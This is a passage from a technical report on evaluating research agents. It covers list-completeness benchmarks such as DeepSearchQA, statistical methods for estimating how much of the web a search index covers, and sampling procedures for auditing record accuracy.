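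### DeepSearchQA

DeepSearchQA, which Google researchers described in January 2026, is the main test of whether agents can produce complete lists. It has 900 handwritten questions in 17 fields. One asks for all countries that had between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85% in 2023, according to the World Bank. Some questions have only one answer. The questions refer to fixed dates or data, so the correct answers shouldn't change.

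Three reviewers researched the questions without seeing the reference answers. When a reviewer's answer differed from the reference, the team worked out whether the reference was wrong, the reviewer was wrong or the question was ambiguous, and removed the ambiguous questions. This check matters because an agent loses points for finding a correct item that the reference omits.

Gupta and colleagues report two main scores. One is F1, with precision and recall calculated over list items instead of words, and then averaged over the questions. The other is the share of "fully correct" answers, which contain every item in the reference and nothing else. They use the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether differently worded items match.

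Suppose the reference list has ten items and two agents each return an answer that is not fully correct. The first returns only nine of the items, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95. The second returns all ten plus two wrong ones, which gives a precision of 0.83, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91.

The best system in the January paper, Google's Gemini Deep Research agent, had an F1 of 81.9 but got only 66.1% of the questions fully correct. GPT-5 Pro was practically level on fully correct answers, at 65.2%, with an F1 of 79.0. The Gemini agent's remaining answers divide as follows:

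| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| All correct items, plus wrong ones | 10.3% |
| Some correct items, but not all | 13.7% |
| No correct items | 10.0% |

The paper attributes the gap between the two scores to stopping early and to padding the list. In one case of stopping early, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently contained all the data, couldn't open it and gave up. The Gemini agent found the same spreadsheet but kept looking elsewhere and got part of the answer. An agent pads the list when it adds doubtful items to avoid missing any. Telling an agent to be more inclusive or more cautious will tend to reduce one failure but worsen the other. Checking each candidate more carefully can reduce padding without losing correct items.

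#### What eight attempts can reach

Gupta and colleagues also report that the fully correct rate rose from 67.2% with one attempt to 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight. This does not necessarily mean that an agent that tries eight times will deliver a complete list 86% of the time.

*Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) describes the comparison as pass@8 against pass@1, on 200 of the questions. Under the usual definition, pass@8 counts a question as solved if at least one of the eight answers is correct. The grader can recognize that answer because it has the reference list, but a user would have up to eight different lists and nothing to check them against. The 86% is therefore the highest score possible for any method that picks one of the eight, and a real method would score lower. Merging the lists could in principle do better, because one attempt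 may find items another missed, but the merged list would also include every attempt's false items.

The choice of measure can change a score greatly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 79.9% of single attempts on a different benchmark, which tests the use of software tools. At least one of three attempts succeeded on 88.0% of the tasks, and all three succeeded on 71.3%.

Repeated attempts brought only a small gain, and the agent still failed about 14% of the questions after eight attempts. If attempts failed independently, two would solve 89% of the questions (1 − 0.328^2) and eight would solve nearly all of them. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete.

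#### Newer scores

Scores rose quickly during 2026. LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* leaderboard gives an F1 of 95.0 for Kimi K3, from July. In June, thezvi's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported 94.2% for Claude Mythos 5, presumably also F1. These figures can be compared with the 81.9 from January, but not with the 66.1%.

An agent's average F1 can't be lower than its fully correct rate, since an exact list scores 1 and any other list scores at least 0. The size of the gap depends on how well its imperfect answers score. The Gemini agent's imperfect answers had an average F1 of 0.47. If Kimi K3's did too, an overall F1 of 0.950 would mean that 91% of its answers were fully correct. If they averaged 0.67, it would mean 85%. Some leaderboards seem to mix the two scores. LLM Stats lists Kimi K2.6 at 0.830, which is probably a fully correct rate, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.931, which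 is probably an F1.

Even a near-perfect score would be little evidence that an agent could answer the permit question. Most of the example questions in the paper name their source, such as the World Bank or Statistics Canada, so the agent has to find a few official tables and filter them correctly. But permits are scattered over hundreds of websites, and nobody has the full list. A benchmark needs reference answers, so it tends to leave out the questions for which a complete list would be most valuable.

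### Separating effort, engine and model

A single score for an agent mixes the quality of the model, the quality of the search engine and the amount of searching. OpenRouter varied these separately on DeepSearchQA, in runs from 2026. It set a maximum number of turns, meaning rounds in which the model can search, and counted only fully correct answers:

| Model | Engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
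|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Parallel | 34.8% | 58.0% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Perplexity | 38.9% | 64.7% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Exa | 33.3% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Parallel | 42.7% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Perplexity | 45.1% | 59.8% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Exa | 41.7% | 57.9% | 69.0% |

The number of turns made by far the largest difference. With Claude Opus 5 and Parallel, going from 1 turn to 25 added 42 points, while the three engines at 25 turns were only 6.5 points apart. Scores were still rising at 25 turns, but the average cost per question also rose, from $0.12 to $0.74 and then to $3.32.

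More searching can also make up for a weaker search engine, though not always. With Claude Opus 5, Perplexity was 6.7 points ahead of Parallel at 5 turns. At 25 turns the two were level, but Exa was still about 6 points behind both.

GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 6 to 8 points when each had one turn, but lost by 2 to 3 points when each had 25. Part of the one-turn scores may come from memory, because the questions are public and the models may have seen them in training. These runs don't include a test without search to check this.

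Cheaper models' scores varied more between engines. At 25 turns, GPT-5.6 Luna got 73.0% with Perplexity, 67.0% with Exa and 63.0% with Parallel, but the first two figures come from only 100 questions each. With 73 correct out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be between 64% and 81%. Claude Opus 5 at 25 turns was tested on 745 questions with Parallel, 447 with Perplexity and 444 with Exa. On samples of that size, the half-point difference between Parallel and Perplexity is too small to distinguish from chance, but the lower score with Exa than with Parallel probably reflects a real difference.

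OpenRouter's agents could read only the excerpts in search results. Opening full pages and running code would have helped with questions that depend on a large table or spreadsheet, but the agents couldn't do either. The absolute scores are therefore lower than the same models would reach in a complete research product.

#### Scry's result

An agent using Scry answered 71.8% of all 900 questions in Google's DeepSearchQA benchmark fully correctly. According to Scry's front page, Google's Gemini agent scored 66.1% with the same judge model and grading prompt. Using the same judge matters because a different one can shift scores by 10 to 25 points on DRACO, another test of research agents, according to Anthropic. Scry's operator has published every question, grade and transcript of the agent's searches.

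A lead of nearly six points on 900 questions is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that database queries are better than repeated searching. Google announced its result in December 2025, and models had improved a lot by September 2026, when the comparison was on Scry's front page. In OpenRouter's runs, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.0% to 77.0% with ordinary search engines at 25 turns, and Scry's 71.8% is within that range.

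### Tests with a fixed collection

On the live web, two agents never search quite the same material, because pages change and search engines adjust their rankings. Chen, Ma and colleagues, in *BrowseComp-Plus*, removed this difference by giving every agent the same 100,195 documents and 830 questions. They started from a benchmark of hard questions with single answers, gave OpenAI's o3 the answers, and had it look for supporting pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and replacing inadequate ones. The researchers added misleading pages from web searches to make the task harder.

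GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Its score rose to 70.1% with a strong embedding model, and it used slightly fewer searches. The same change raised Claude Opus 4's score from 15.5% to 36.1%. These gains are much larger than the gaps between OpenRouter's engines, probably because BM25 alone is far weaker than any modern commercial engine.

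Each question has one answer, but answering it takes about six documents on average, so the share of those documents that the agent finds is much like recall on a list. GPT-5 found 62% of them with BM25 and 79% with the embedding model. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions, compared with 35.4% when it had to find the documents itself with the same embedding model. Most of its failures therefore came from searching, which depends on the agent's queries as well as the search engine.

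In these tests, agents normally saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, which gives some idea of how much accuracy agents may lose by relying on OpenRouter's excerpts. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions from memory, without any search, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it had been trained on the original benchmark. The best accuracy has since reached 83.1%, according to Wizwand's *Search based question answering*. But the collection is about a millionth the size of a 100-billion-document index, and retrieval tends to get harder as a collection grows.

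### Breadth and depth in open-ended reports

Some requests, such as one for a report on the history of the temperance movement, call for completeness but can't be answered with a definite list. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) test how much of its subject such a report covers. For each topic, they start from a Wikipedia article and follow its links up to three steps, with Claude Opus 4.8 choosing the relevant ones. Each test case uses ten branches of the resulting tree. Every link in those branches becomes a criterion, which checks whether the report covers the relation between the two linked things. The 144 cases have about 306 criteria each, which the agents don't see.

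Breadth is the unweighted average coverage of the ten branches. Depth gives more weight to the branches that the report develops best, and reduces the credit for distant facts when the report skips the link that connects them. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, √(breadth × depth), so strength in one only partly makes up for weakness in the other. A report with 0.9 for breadth and 0.1 for depth scores 0.3, while the ordinary average would be 0.5.

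Claude Opus 5 did best of 16 agents, with 53.1% for breadth, 61.9% for depth and 57.0% overall. Grok 4.5 came second with 51.0%. Average coverage ranged from 54% for software development to 29% for industrial topics.

The search setup also affected the score. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% overall with its own web search and 47.9% when it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, with most of the improvement in breadth. However, the comparison favors the Wikipedia setup because the criteria come from Wikipedia.

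An agent that scored 57% didn't necessarily miss 43% of what the user wanted, because a good report leaves out minor relations and the agents had no list of what to include. The scores also don't penalize false statements or padding, so a report can gain from adding more material. Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases using another model, Kimi K2.6, to choose the links and write the criteria. Claude Opus 5 still had the highest average, but its score fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, so the percentage depends heavily on which model wrote the criteria.

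## Measuring how much of the web is covered

An agent can list only what its index returns, so a user who needs a complete list has to know how much the index covers. Coverage is the share of a given set of pages that the index holds, so the percentage depends on which pages are counted. Suppose an index holds 900 pages from a council's website. It covers 90% of the site if the site has only 1,000 pages, all of which a crawler can reach by following links, but 30% if there are another 2,000 pages that can be reached only through a search form.

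Coverage can't be measured as a share of the whole web because servers can generate valid pages without end. It can be measured against a set with a defined unit, boundary and date range, such as all permits for more than 30 homes that a country's councils approved between 1 March and 31 May 2026. The unit matters because a permit may appear on several pages, so an index could hold only half of those pages and still cover nearly all the permits.

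It is also unclear what it means for an index to "hold" a page. Search engines divide their indexes into tiers and don't search every tier for every query, according to Stanford NLP's *Index size and estimation*. A page deep inside a website may appear only when the user restricts the search to that site. An engine can also return a page it has never fetched, because it knows the address from links. An operator who counts stored pages will therefore get a different figure from a customer who counts the pages that searches return, and the customer's figure is the relevant one for a research agent.

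### Checking against a complete list

The strongest evidence comes from a complete list compiled independently of the index, such as a company register or a ministry's record of permits. An auditor draws a random sample from the list and searches the index for each item. If 300 of 400 items turn up, coverage is about 75%, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. This margin hardly depends on the length of the list, so 400 searches work about as well for a million companies as for 10,000.

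Some websites number their items in sequence, which is equivalent to providing a complete list. Reddit gives each new post the next number from a single counter, so Scry can compare the posts it holds from each month with the numbers Reddit assigned that month. This shows how many posts are missing but not their contents.

*The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) describes an earlier check of this kind on data from 2006 to 2016, which found 0.65% of posts and 0.043% of comments missing. When people collected the data again, the same ID numbers were missing, which suggests that Reddit's own system may have skipped them and that some of these posts and comments may never have existed. Checking for gaps in numbering can also miss omissions. If a national inspector grants a permit on appeal, outside the council's numbering, the index can omit it without leaving a gap.

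Many lists that auditors treat as complete are missing entries. In *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling*, Qi, Qi and Wagh (2026) used a crawler and a language model to find makers of semiconductor equipment. They checked the results against a list of 195 companies compiled from trade associations, exhibitor lists and industry publications. The system had found 19 of them (9.7%). They acknowledge that their list may omit small firms and include some that no longer exist. They also matched companies by name, so a firm that appeared under different names in the list and the results counted as missing.

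A register may also include things that have no web page. A builder without one will count as a miss, even though there was no page for a crawler to find. The auditor should decide beforehand whether to count all builders or only those with a page somewhere on the web.

### Probing with known items

Without a complete list, an auditor can still collect some pages or facts from outside the index and test whether searches return them. The results show how well the index covers the kind of material those items came from. A test using newspaper articles, for example, gives little evidence about coverage of council permits.

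NEEDLE, the benchmark by Gusev and colleagues, draws many of its items this way. It uses company facts from US financial filings and from GLEIF, a register of legal entities, along with research papers and court opinions. Some queries describe a paper by a detail from its full text, which distinguishes engines that index whole documents from those that store only titles and similar data. It draws new items every day or hour, so an operator can't prepare for them.

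NEEDLE's headline scores compare each engine with the best results from all the tested engines combined. Keenable, which runs the benchmark, scored 75%, Exa 74% and Google 53%. These scores don't measure coverage, however, because a page that no engine returned doesn't lower any engine's score. To estimate coverage, an auditor would divide the number of items an engine returned by the number sampled, including those that every engine missed.

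Drawing a fair sample of pages is difficult. Stanford NLP describes the biases of several methods. Searches logged by a group of people reflect that group's interests. A program can contact random internet addresses and collect the pages it finds there, but this favors sites with few pages, and many sites may share one address. A program that follows random links can't reach every page, and nobody knows how long it must run before its sample becomes representative.

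In 1999, Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles of the electronics company NEC estimated the size of the web by sampling random servers. Chalmers reported that they examined 2,500 servers, found an average of 289 pages on each, and multiplied by an estimated 2.8 million servers to get about 800 million pages. The largest search engine, Northern Light, had indexed 128 million, or 16%. An average like this is unreliable because a few enormous sites can hold a large share of all pages, and a sample of 2,500 servers may include too many of them or none.

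Another approach samples pages from the search engines themselves. Bharat and Broder, in *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap*, sent random combinations of words to one engine in 1997 and picked a random page from the first 100 results. They then searched the other engines for that page, using about eight of its most distinctive words. In November, 39% of the pages sampled from AltaVista were also in HotBot, and 50% of those sampled from HotBot were also in AltaVista. Both percentages refer to the same shared pages, so AltaVista's index was 50/39, or about 1.28, times the size of HotBot's. Only 1.4% of the pages indexed by at least one of four engines were in all four.

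This method measures relative size, not coverage. It also favors long pages, because they match more queries. Bharat and Broder used inside access to AltaVista to draw pages at random, and preliminary tests showed less overlap between engines. This suggests that the pages easiest to sample were also the most likely to be in several engines. Later researchers corrected for this by estimating how likely each page was to enter the sample and giving easily sampled pages less weight. For example, a page that matches 200 of the possible queries should count for a hundredth as much as a page that matches 2.

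A failed probe doesn't show whether the crawler, the extractor or the ranking lost the page. Searching only the page's own site helps to separate these cases. If the page appears there but not in an ordinary search, it is in the index and the problem is in retrieval.

### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates the size of an unseen population from the overlap between samples. In Penn State's *Smart Search*, Giles explains it with frogs in a pond. A researcher catches n1 frogs, marks them and puts them back. After they have mixed with the others, the researcher catches n2 frogs and finds marks on m of them. If the second catch is a fair sample of the pond's N frogs, the marked share should be the same in the catch as in the pond:

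m / n2 = n1 / N, and therefore N = n1 × n2 / m

With 100 marked frogs and a second catch of 80, of which 20 have marks, the pond contains about 400.

Lawrence and Giles applied this to the web in a study published in 1998, which they summarize in *Searching the Web* (1999). In December 1997 they sent 575 queries from NEC employees, mostly scientists, to six search engines. They downloaded the results, about 150,000 pages, and kept only pages that contained the search terms. From the overlap between the two largest engines, HotBot and AltaVista, they estimated that HotBot held about 34% of the pages that search engines could index. HotBot reported 110 million pages, so they estimated the total at about 320 million.

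They called this a lower bound because both engines favored popular pages and site owners could submit the same page to both. This made the overlap m larger than chance would produce, which makes N smaller.

In *How Large Is the World Wide Web?*, Dobra and Fienberg reanalyzed the same data and found clear evidence of this problem. The six engines had found 49,416 different pages for the 575 queries. When they applied the simple formula to each of the 15 pairs of engines, 8 of the 15 estimates of the total number of relevant pages were below the number the engines had already found.

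They replaced the formula with a model in which some pages are easier to find than others. If p is the probability that engine j has page i, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = θi + βj

Here θi measures how easy the page is to find, and βj how much the engine tends to find. Fitted to all the queries together, the model put the number of relevant pages at about 184,000, so the six engines had found only 27% of them. Using HotBot's reported size, this scales up to 788 million pages on the web, about 2.5 times the original estimate. A second way of fitting the model gave slightly higher coverage:

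| Engine | Coverage, Lawrence and Giles | Coverage, Dobra and Fienberg |
|---|---|---|
| HotBot | 34% | 14–15% |
| AltaVista | 28% | 10–11% |
| Northern Light | 20% | 7–8% |
| Excite | 14% | 5–6% |
| Infoseek | 10% | 4% |
| Lycos | 3% | 1% |
| All six together | about two-thirds | 27–30% |

The engines rank in the same order and have nearly the same relative sizes in both analyses, but their estimated coverage of the web falls by more than half from one to the other. Comparisons between engines are therefore much more reliable than estimates of how much of the web any of them covers.

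Dobra and Fienberg give a 95% interval of 742 to 856 million pages, but the interval ignores the uncertainty in HotBot's reported size. If HotBot had 80 million pages, as another source reported, the web could have had as few as 520 million. Scaling by Excite's reported size instead gives 974 million. Bharat and Broder, working a month before Lawrence and Giles, had guessed at least 200 million.

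### How unequal pages distort the estimate

A made-up example shows how large the error can be even when two crawlers work separately and don't copy from each other. Suppose there are 100,000 pages. Each crawler has a 90% chance of catching any page in the easy half and a 10% chance of catching any page in the hard half:

| Pages | Number | Caught by each crawler | Caught by both | Caught by neither |
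|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50,000 | 45,000 | 40,500 | 500 |
| Hard | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 40,500 |
| All | 100,000 | 50,000 | 41,000 | 41,000 |

The formula gives 50,000 × 50,000 / 41,000, or about 61,000 pages. Together the crawlers have found 59,000, so they appear to cover 97% of the pages when they actually cover 59%. A third crawler biased toward the same pages would seem to confirm the result, since the other two would already have found most of its pages.

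Applying the formula to each half separately removes the error. The easy pages give 45,000 × 45,000 / 40,500 = 50,000, and the hard pages give 5,000 × 5,000 / 500 = 50,000. An auditor should therefore split pages by any visible trait that affects how easily a crawler finds them, such as language or type of site. Some differences will remain hidden, so the estimate will usually still be too low.

No split can reveal pages that neither crawler could find. If the example had another 100,000 pages behind a login, the total and the last column of the table would change, but the other numbers and the estimate would stay the same.

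Bad matching causes the opposite error, making the estimate too high. The formula would put the number of news domains at about 370,000 when applied to the two news collections that El Ouadi and Beskow compared. But if the stray "www." prefixes hid half of the true matches, the estimate should be about 185,000. The estimate is also too high when crawlers specialize in different languages or regions, because they overlap less than chance would predict.

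Ecologists have a related method for more than two samples, called Chao1. It uses the number of items seen exactly once, f1, and exactly twice, f2. If most items have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. With S different items seen so far, the estimate is

N = S + f1² / (2 × f2)

Qi and colleagues used this method on their search for equipment makers. After five rounds of crawling they had 664 items, of which 587 had appeared once and 51 twice. The formula gives an estimated total of 4,042 items, so the estimated coverage is 16.4%. They compare this with the 9.7% from their list of companies, but the two figures have different denominators. Only 127 of the 664 items were companies, and the rest were products, places and branches of the industry.

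The estimate of 4,042 is also doubtful. The crawler looked for new areas in each round, which made repeat sightings rare and the estimate too high. A name that the language model garbled would also appear only once and look like a rare find. Fitting a curve to the growth of the same collection gave a total of 1,136. Because the two estimates differ so much, neither is a sound basis for deciding when to stop searching.

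### Overlap between successive crawls

An operator who crawls the same sites repeatedly can estimate coverage without a second crawler. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) models the addresses that a crawler could collect as an urn of N balls. Between crawls, a share α of the balls stays in the urn, and new balls replace the rest. Each crawl draws M balls at random, so its coverage c is M/N.

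An address from the first crawl is still in the urn at crawl T with probability α^(T−1). If it is, the crawler draws it with probability c. The share of the first crawl that appears again in crawl T is therefore

f(T) = c × α^(T−1)

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, log f(T) = log c + (T − 1) log α. The slope gives the rate at which addresses disappear. The line's value at T = 1 gives the coverage, because it estimates how much two separate crawls made at the same moment would overlap, without requiring the second crawl.

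They fitted this line to 15 crawls of German university websites made between December 2013 and December 2021. Each crawl started from about 150 universities and stopped at roughly 100 million records. The fit gave a coverage of 46% and showed 27% of addresses disappearing each year. At these rates, two crawls a year apart share about 34% of their addresses, and two crawls four years apart share 13%. Half of the addresses disappear within about 2.2 years, which agrees with an earlier study of how long web pages last.

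The 46% refers only to addresses that this crawler could reach with its starting points and rules. Every crawl began at the same homepages and worked outward, so pages near the homepages were more likely to appear every time. The model assumes instead that each crawl was equally likely to include any of these addresses. The uneven chances raise the overlap between crawls, and probably the estimated coverage too. The model also assumes that the number of addresses stays constant. When the researchers fitted the model to each starting crawl separately, coverage appeared to rise over the years, but they couldn't tell whether the crawls had improved or the universities' sites had shrunk. The method also counts addresses rather than content, so if a university redesigns its site and changes every address, the model treats all the old pages as gone, even if the text is the same.

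Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano tested the assumption of equal probability in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (July 2026). They estimated c and α once from the overlap between pairs of crawls, and again from how quickly the number of distinct addresses grew as crawls accumulated. Both methods would give the same values if all addresses behaved alike, but the values differed for the German universities and for Common Crawl.

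A better model adds a permanent core of pages that never disappear and that every crawl collects, which make up a share κ of the urn. The overlap between crawls t periods apart becomes κ + (1 − κ) × c × α^t, where c and α now describe only the pages outside the core. For the German sites, κ was about 0.06 and c about 0.51, so each crawl covered 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.51, or 54% of the urn. The earlier estimate was 46%, but the new fit also used a shorter period.

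For Common Crawl, the researchers counted domains instead of pages. They found a core of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.78, which implies that each crawl reaches roughly 87% of the domains in its urn. This is a much weaker claim than covering 87% of the web, because the urn contains only domains that are eligible under Common Crawl's rules, and a domain counts as reached if the crawl fetches even one of its pages. Even with a core, the two methods gave somewhat different values of c, so the domains outside the core are probably a mixture as well.

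### Results by language, region and type of site

An overall coverage figure mostly reflects the largest group of pages. Suppose 98% of the pages in a set are in English and 2% are in Basque. An index that covers 95% of the English pages and 40% of the Basque ones covers 93.9% of the set. Someone researching Basque villages could not tell from that figure that the index is missing 60% of the Basque pages.

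Differences between search engines can also vary by country. *A Comparison of Source Distribution and Result Overlap in Web Search Engines* (Yagci, Sünkler and colleagues, 2022) compared the top ten results for thousands of popular queries in Germany and the United States. Google's results included 13% more domains than Bing's for the American queries, but only 2% more for the German ones. These figures measure variety in the top results, not index size, but an auditor who tested only American queries would have overstated Google's advantage in Germany.

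Coverage estimates also depend on the subject of the queries. Dobra and Fienberg describe a 1998 study by Bradlow and Schmittlein that used 20 marketing phrases and concluded that six search engines covered about 90% of the relevant pages. Dobra and Fienberg's own estimate, for the queries from NEC, was below 30%. Part of this gap comes from the statistical models, but marketing pages were probably also much easier for crawlers to find than the obscure material scientists wanted.

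The test queries also have to suit the group. Bharat and Broder took their random words from pages in Yahoo's directory and warned that such a collection may lean heavily toward English. They suggested building a separate word list for each language and restricting the search to particular domains to measure one part of the web.

An auditor of a council-permit index might group permits by whether they come from large cities or small districts, whether the site publishes tables or scanned documents, and which official language they are in. With 100 items sampled from each group, the margin of error for a group is at most about 10 percentage points. That is small enough to detect that an index covers 90% of the cities' permits but only 40% of the small districts'. To combine the groups into one figure, the auditor has to weight each by its real size, not by its share of the sample.

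### Lists built by agents that share a search engine

Capture-recapture can also test how complete a list built by several agents is, but agents using the same search engine are not independent samples. Suppose two agents each find 100 permits, and 90 appear on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 100 × 100 / 90, or about 111 permits. The agents' combined list has 110, so it looks 99% complete. But neither agent could have found a permit from a council that the engine's crawler never visited. The 111 estimates how many permits similar searches in this engine can find. It can help an agent decide when to stop using the engine, but it doesn't show how many permits exist.

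Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a similar problem where the true number was known. Theodoro replayed AI agents' recorded actions in a software system while several incomplete logs captured them. Two of the logs lost records during the same outages. The 95% interval for an estimate based on the overlap between those two logs contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. The estimate was on average 54 actions too low, in runs with 316 to 353 actions.

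Theodoro then treated the two logs as a single list and compared it with a record of the changes that the actions had left behind. This time the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical reasons. Counting all of those as failures gives 269 of 300.)

The same approach works for the permits. The auditor combines everything that agents found through one engine into a single list. The second list has to come from elsewhere, such as an insurer's records of new housing projects. If the agents' list has 110 permits, the insurer's has 60, and 33 are on both, the estimated total is 110 × 60 / 33 = 200 permits, of which the agents found 55%. With only 60 permits to check, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 160 to 260.

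Even these two lists may not be independent, because large projects are likelier to appear on both. The auditor can show how much this matters by assuming different strengths of dependence. Of the permits on either list, 77 appear only on the agents' list, 27 only on the insurer's and 33 on both. The number on neither is

Γ × 77 × 27 / 33 = 63 × Γ

where Γ is 1 if the lists are independent. If being on one list triples a permit's odds of being on the other, Γ is 3. The total is then 137 + 189 = 326, and the agents found only 34%. In the example with easy and hard pages, Γ would have to be about 21 to give the right answer. The data can't reveal Γ without a further source, so a range of results is more honest than a single figure.

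Theodoro also found that several other faults make the estimate unreliable without making its interval look suspicious. When the logs lost records in blocks of 12, the interval contained the true number in only 56% of simulated tests. An index loses pages in a similar way when its extractor fails on a whole website. Matching also has to be exact. In one environment, matching actions by their descriptions instead of exact identifiers reduced the success rate from 95% to 40%. It is therefore much safer to match permits by the council's reference number than by an address or a builder's name.

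Using a second search engine helps only if it has a separate index. Yagci and colleagues found that Metager, which combines results from other engines, shared up to 78% of its results with Bing. Google and Bing always shared less than 32%, but their indexes may still be similar. An earlier study that Yagci and colleagues cite concluded that the two engines indexed mostly the same sources but ranked them differently. Searching for each known permit in both engines is therefore a better test than comparing their top results.

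Planted results can reveal copying more directly. Gusev and colleagues recount that Google attached made-up results to 100 invented queries in 2011 and saw them appear on Bing weeks later. Most auditors can't alter a search engine's results, but they can check whether two engines share the same unlikely mistakes before treating the engines as separate sources.

### An audit using only queries

An outside auditor can't inspect stored pages or compare successive crawls of a private index. But much of the work is mechanical, and *Efficient Search Engine Measurements* points out that measuring an index's size or freshness doesn't require people to judge relevance. For most purposes, the following procedure is enough:

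1. Write down the set, including its unit, boundary and dates. Leave enough time between the last date and the test for a crawler to have visited the pages.
2. Find a register or another source that doesn't depend on the search engine. Divide it into groups by language, region and type of site, and draw about 100 items at random from each.
3. Open each item's page on the live web. Put items with no public page in a separate category, so that they don't count as failures of the crawler.
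4. Search for each item in three ways: by its title or reference number on its own site, by a distinctive phrase from the text, and by the kind of question a user would ask. Save every result. Repeat some searches on another day, since engines don't always return the same results.
5. Count an item as found only if a result contains the fact itself. Add some invented items to the test, especially if a language model does the checking, to see how often it reports a match that isn't there.
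6. Report each group separately with its margin of error. Even if all 100 items in a group turn up, as much as 3% of the group could plausibly be missing.
7. If there is no suitable register, combine all results from engines that share an index and compare them with an independent list. Report the capture-recapture estimate for several values of Γ, and state which pages neither source could have found.
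8. Draw new items for the next audit. Once the operator knows the old ones, adding those pages to the index would raise the score without improving coverage of anything else.

The audit needs 3,600 searches, with three searches for each item in 12 groups of 100. Exa and Keenable both offer searches at $4 per 1,000, so these would cost about $14. Finding an independent source and checking the matches will take far more effort than running the searches.

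## Measuring how accurate the records and reports are

An index can include every permit in a country and still contain many incorrect records. Records can be wrong in several ways, each with a different cause, so an operator can't tell from a single accuracy figure what to repair.

### Five checks on one record

Suppose the index holds a record that Harbour Homes got approval for 40 homes at 8 Mill Lane on 12 March 2026. An agent repeats this in a report, with a link as its citation. An auditor can check five things:

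| Check | What the auditor compares | How the Mill Lane record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The program read the source correctly | The record and the stored copy of the page | 12 March was the date of the application |
| It concerns the right entity | The record and the company register | The permit belongs to Harbour Homes (Northern) Ltd, a separate company |
| It is true | The record and the signed decision | The council's page has a typing error, and the decision allows 14 homes |
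| It is still true | The record and the council's register today | The council withdrew the permit in June |
| The citation supports the sentence | The sentence in the report and the page it cites | The link leads to a news article that mentions only the application |

The first check requires the stored copy. Without it, the auditor can't tell a misread page from one that has changed since.

An item can pass one check and fail another. For example, a sentence can match its cited page exactly but be false because the page has a typing error, or it can be true but cite a page that doesn't support it. The fifth check applies to sentences in reports, not to records, so the auditor needs a separate sample of sentences.

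The fourth check depends on how the record is worded. "The council approved 40 homes on 12 March" stays true if the permission is later withdrawn, but "Harbour Homes has permission for 40 homes" doesn't. Storing each event with its date, instead of only a status, prevents some of these errors.

### How many records to check

In a simple random sample, every record has the same chance of selection. To estimate an accuracy of about p to within a margin ε, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs

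n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / ε²

records. For an accuracy near 95% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825. A margin of half a point takes four times as many, about 7,300, while a margin of five points takes only 73.

The formula doesn't include the size of the index, because if 95% of the records are correct, each random draw has a 95% chance of being correct, whether there are a million records or 100 billion. Size matters only when the sample is a noticeable share of the whole. For a table of 10,000 records, a sample of 1,543 would be enough.

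The usual margin of error is unreliable when accuracy is close to 100%. If all 30 records in a small sample are correct, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though records outside the sample may be wrong. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (2025) discusses a Bayesian alternative, a range that contains the true accuracy with a stated probability. If every accuracy is assumed to be equally likely before the sample is checked, 30 correct records out of 30 give a 95% range from 91% to 100%.

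A high average accuracy can hide a field that is often wrong. Suppose each permit record has five fields, four of which are right 99% of the time, while the approval date is right only 79% of the time. The average accuracy across fields is 95%, but about one date in five is wrong. If the errors are independent, only about 76% of records have all five fields right. An operator could truthfully report either 95% or 76% accuracy, depending on whether it counts fields or records.

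A sample of all the records can easily miss a site or language whose records are inaccurate. If one council's site supplies 0.1% of the records, a sample of 1,825 will contain about two of them, and there is a 16% chance that it will contain none. Every record from that site could be wrong without visibly changing the average. If the accuracy for one site or language is near 80%, the auditor needs about 250 records from that group alone to measure it to within five percentage points.

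A workable audit goes as follows:

1. Define the unit (a record or a single field), the set of records and the date on which they should still be true.
2. Draw records at random from the full table. Search results won't do, because a ranking program has already selected them.
3. Draw extra records from important languages, sites and types of page. Weight each group by its real share when calculating the average.
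4. Have a person make the first four checks on each record without seeing any model's verdict. Have a second person repeat some of the work, and report how often they disagree.
5. Count records that nobody could verify separately. If 1,700 of 1,825 are right, 60 are wrong and 65 remain undecided, the sample's accuracy is between 93.2% and 96.7%. Dropping the undecided ones would give 96.6%, which is close to the most favorable assumption.
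6. Publish the results for each field and group as well as the average.

An outside customer usually can't sample records from the whole index. The customer can sample the results of typical queries, but those results may be more or less accurate than the index as a whole.

### Checking facts in groups

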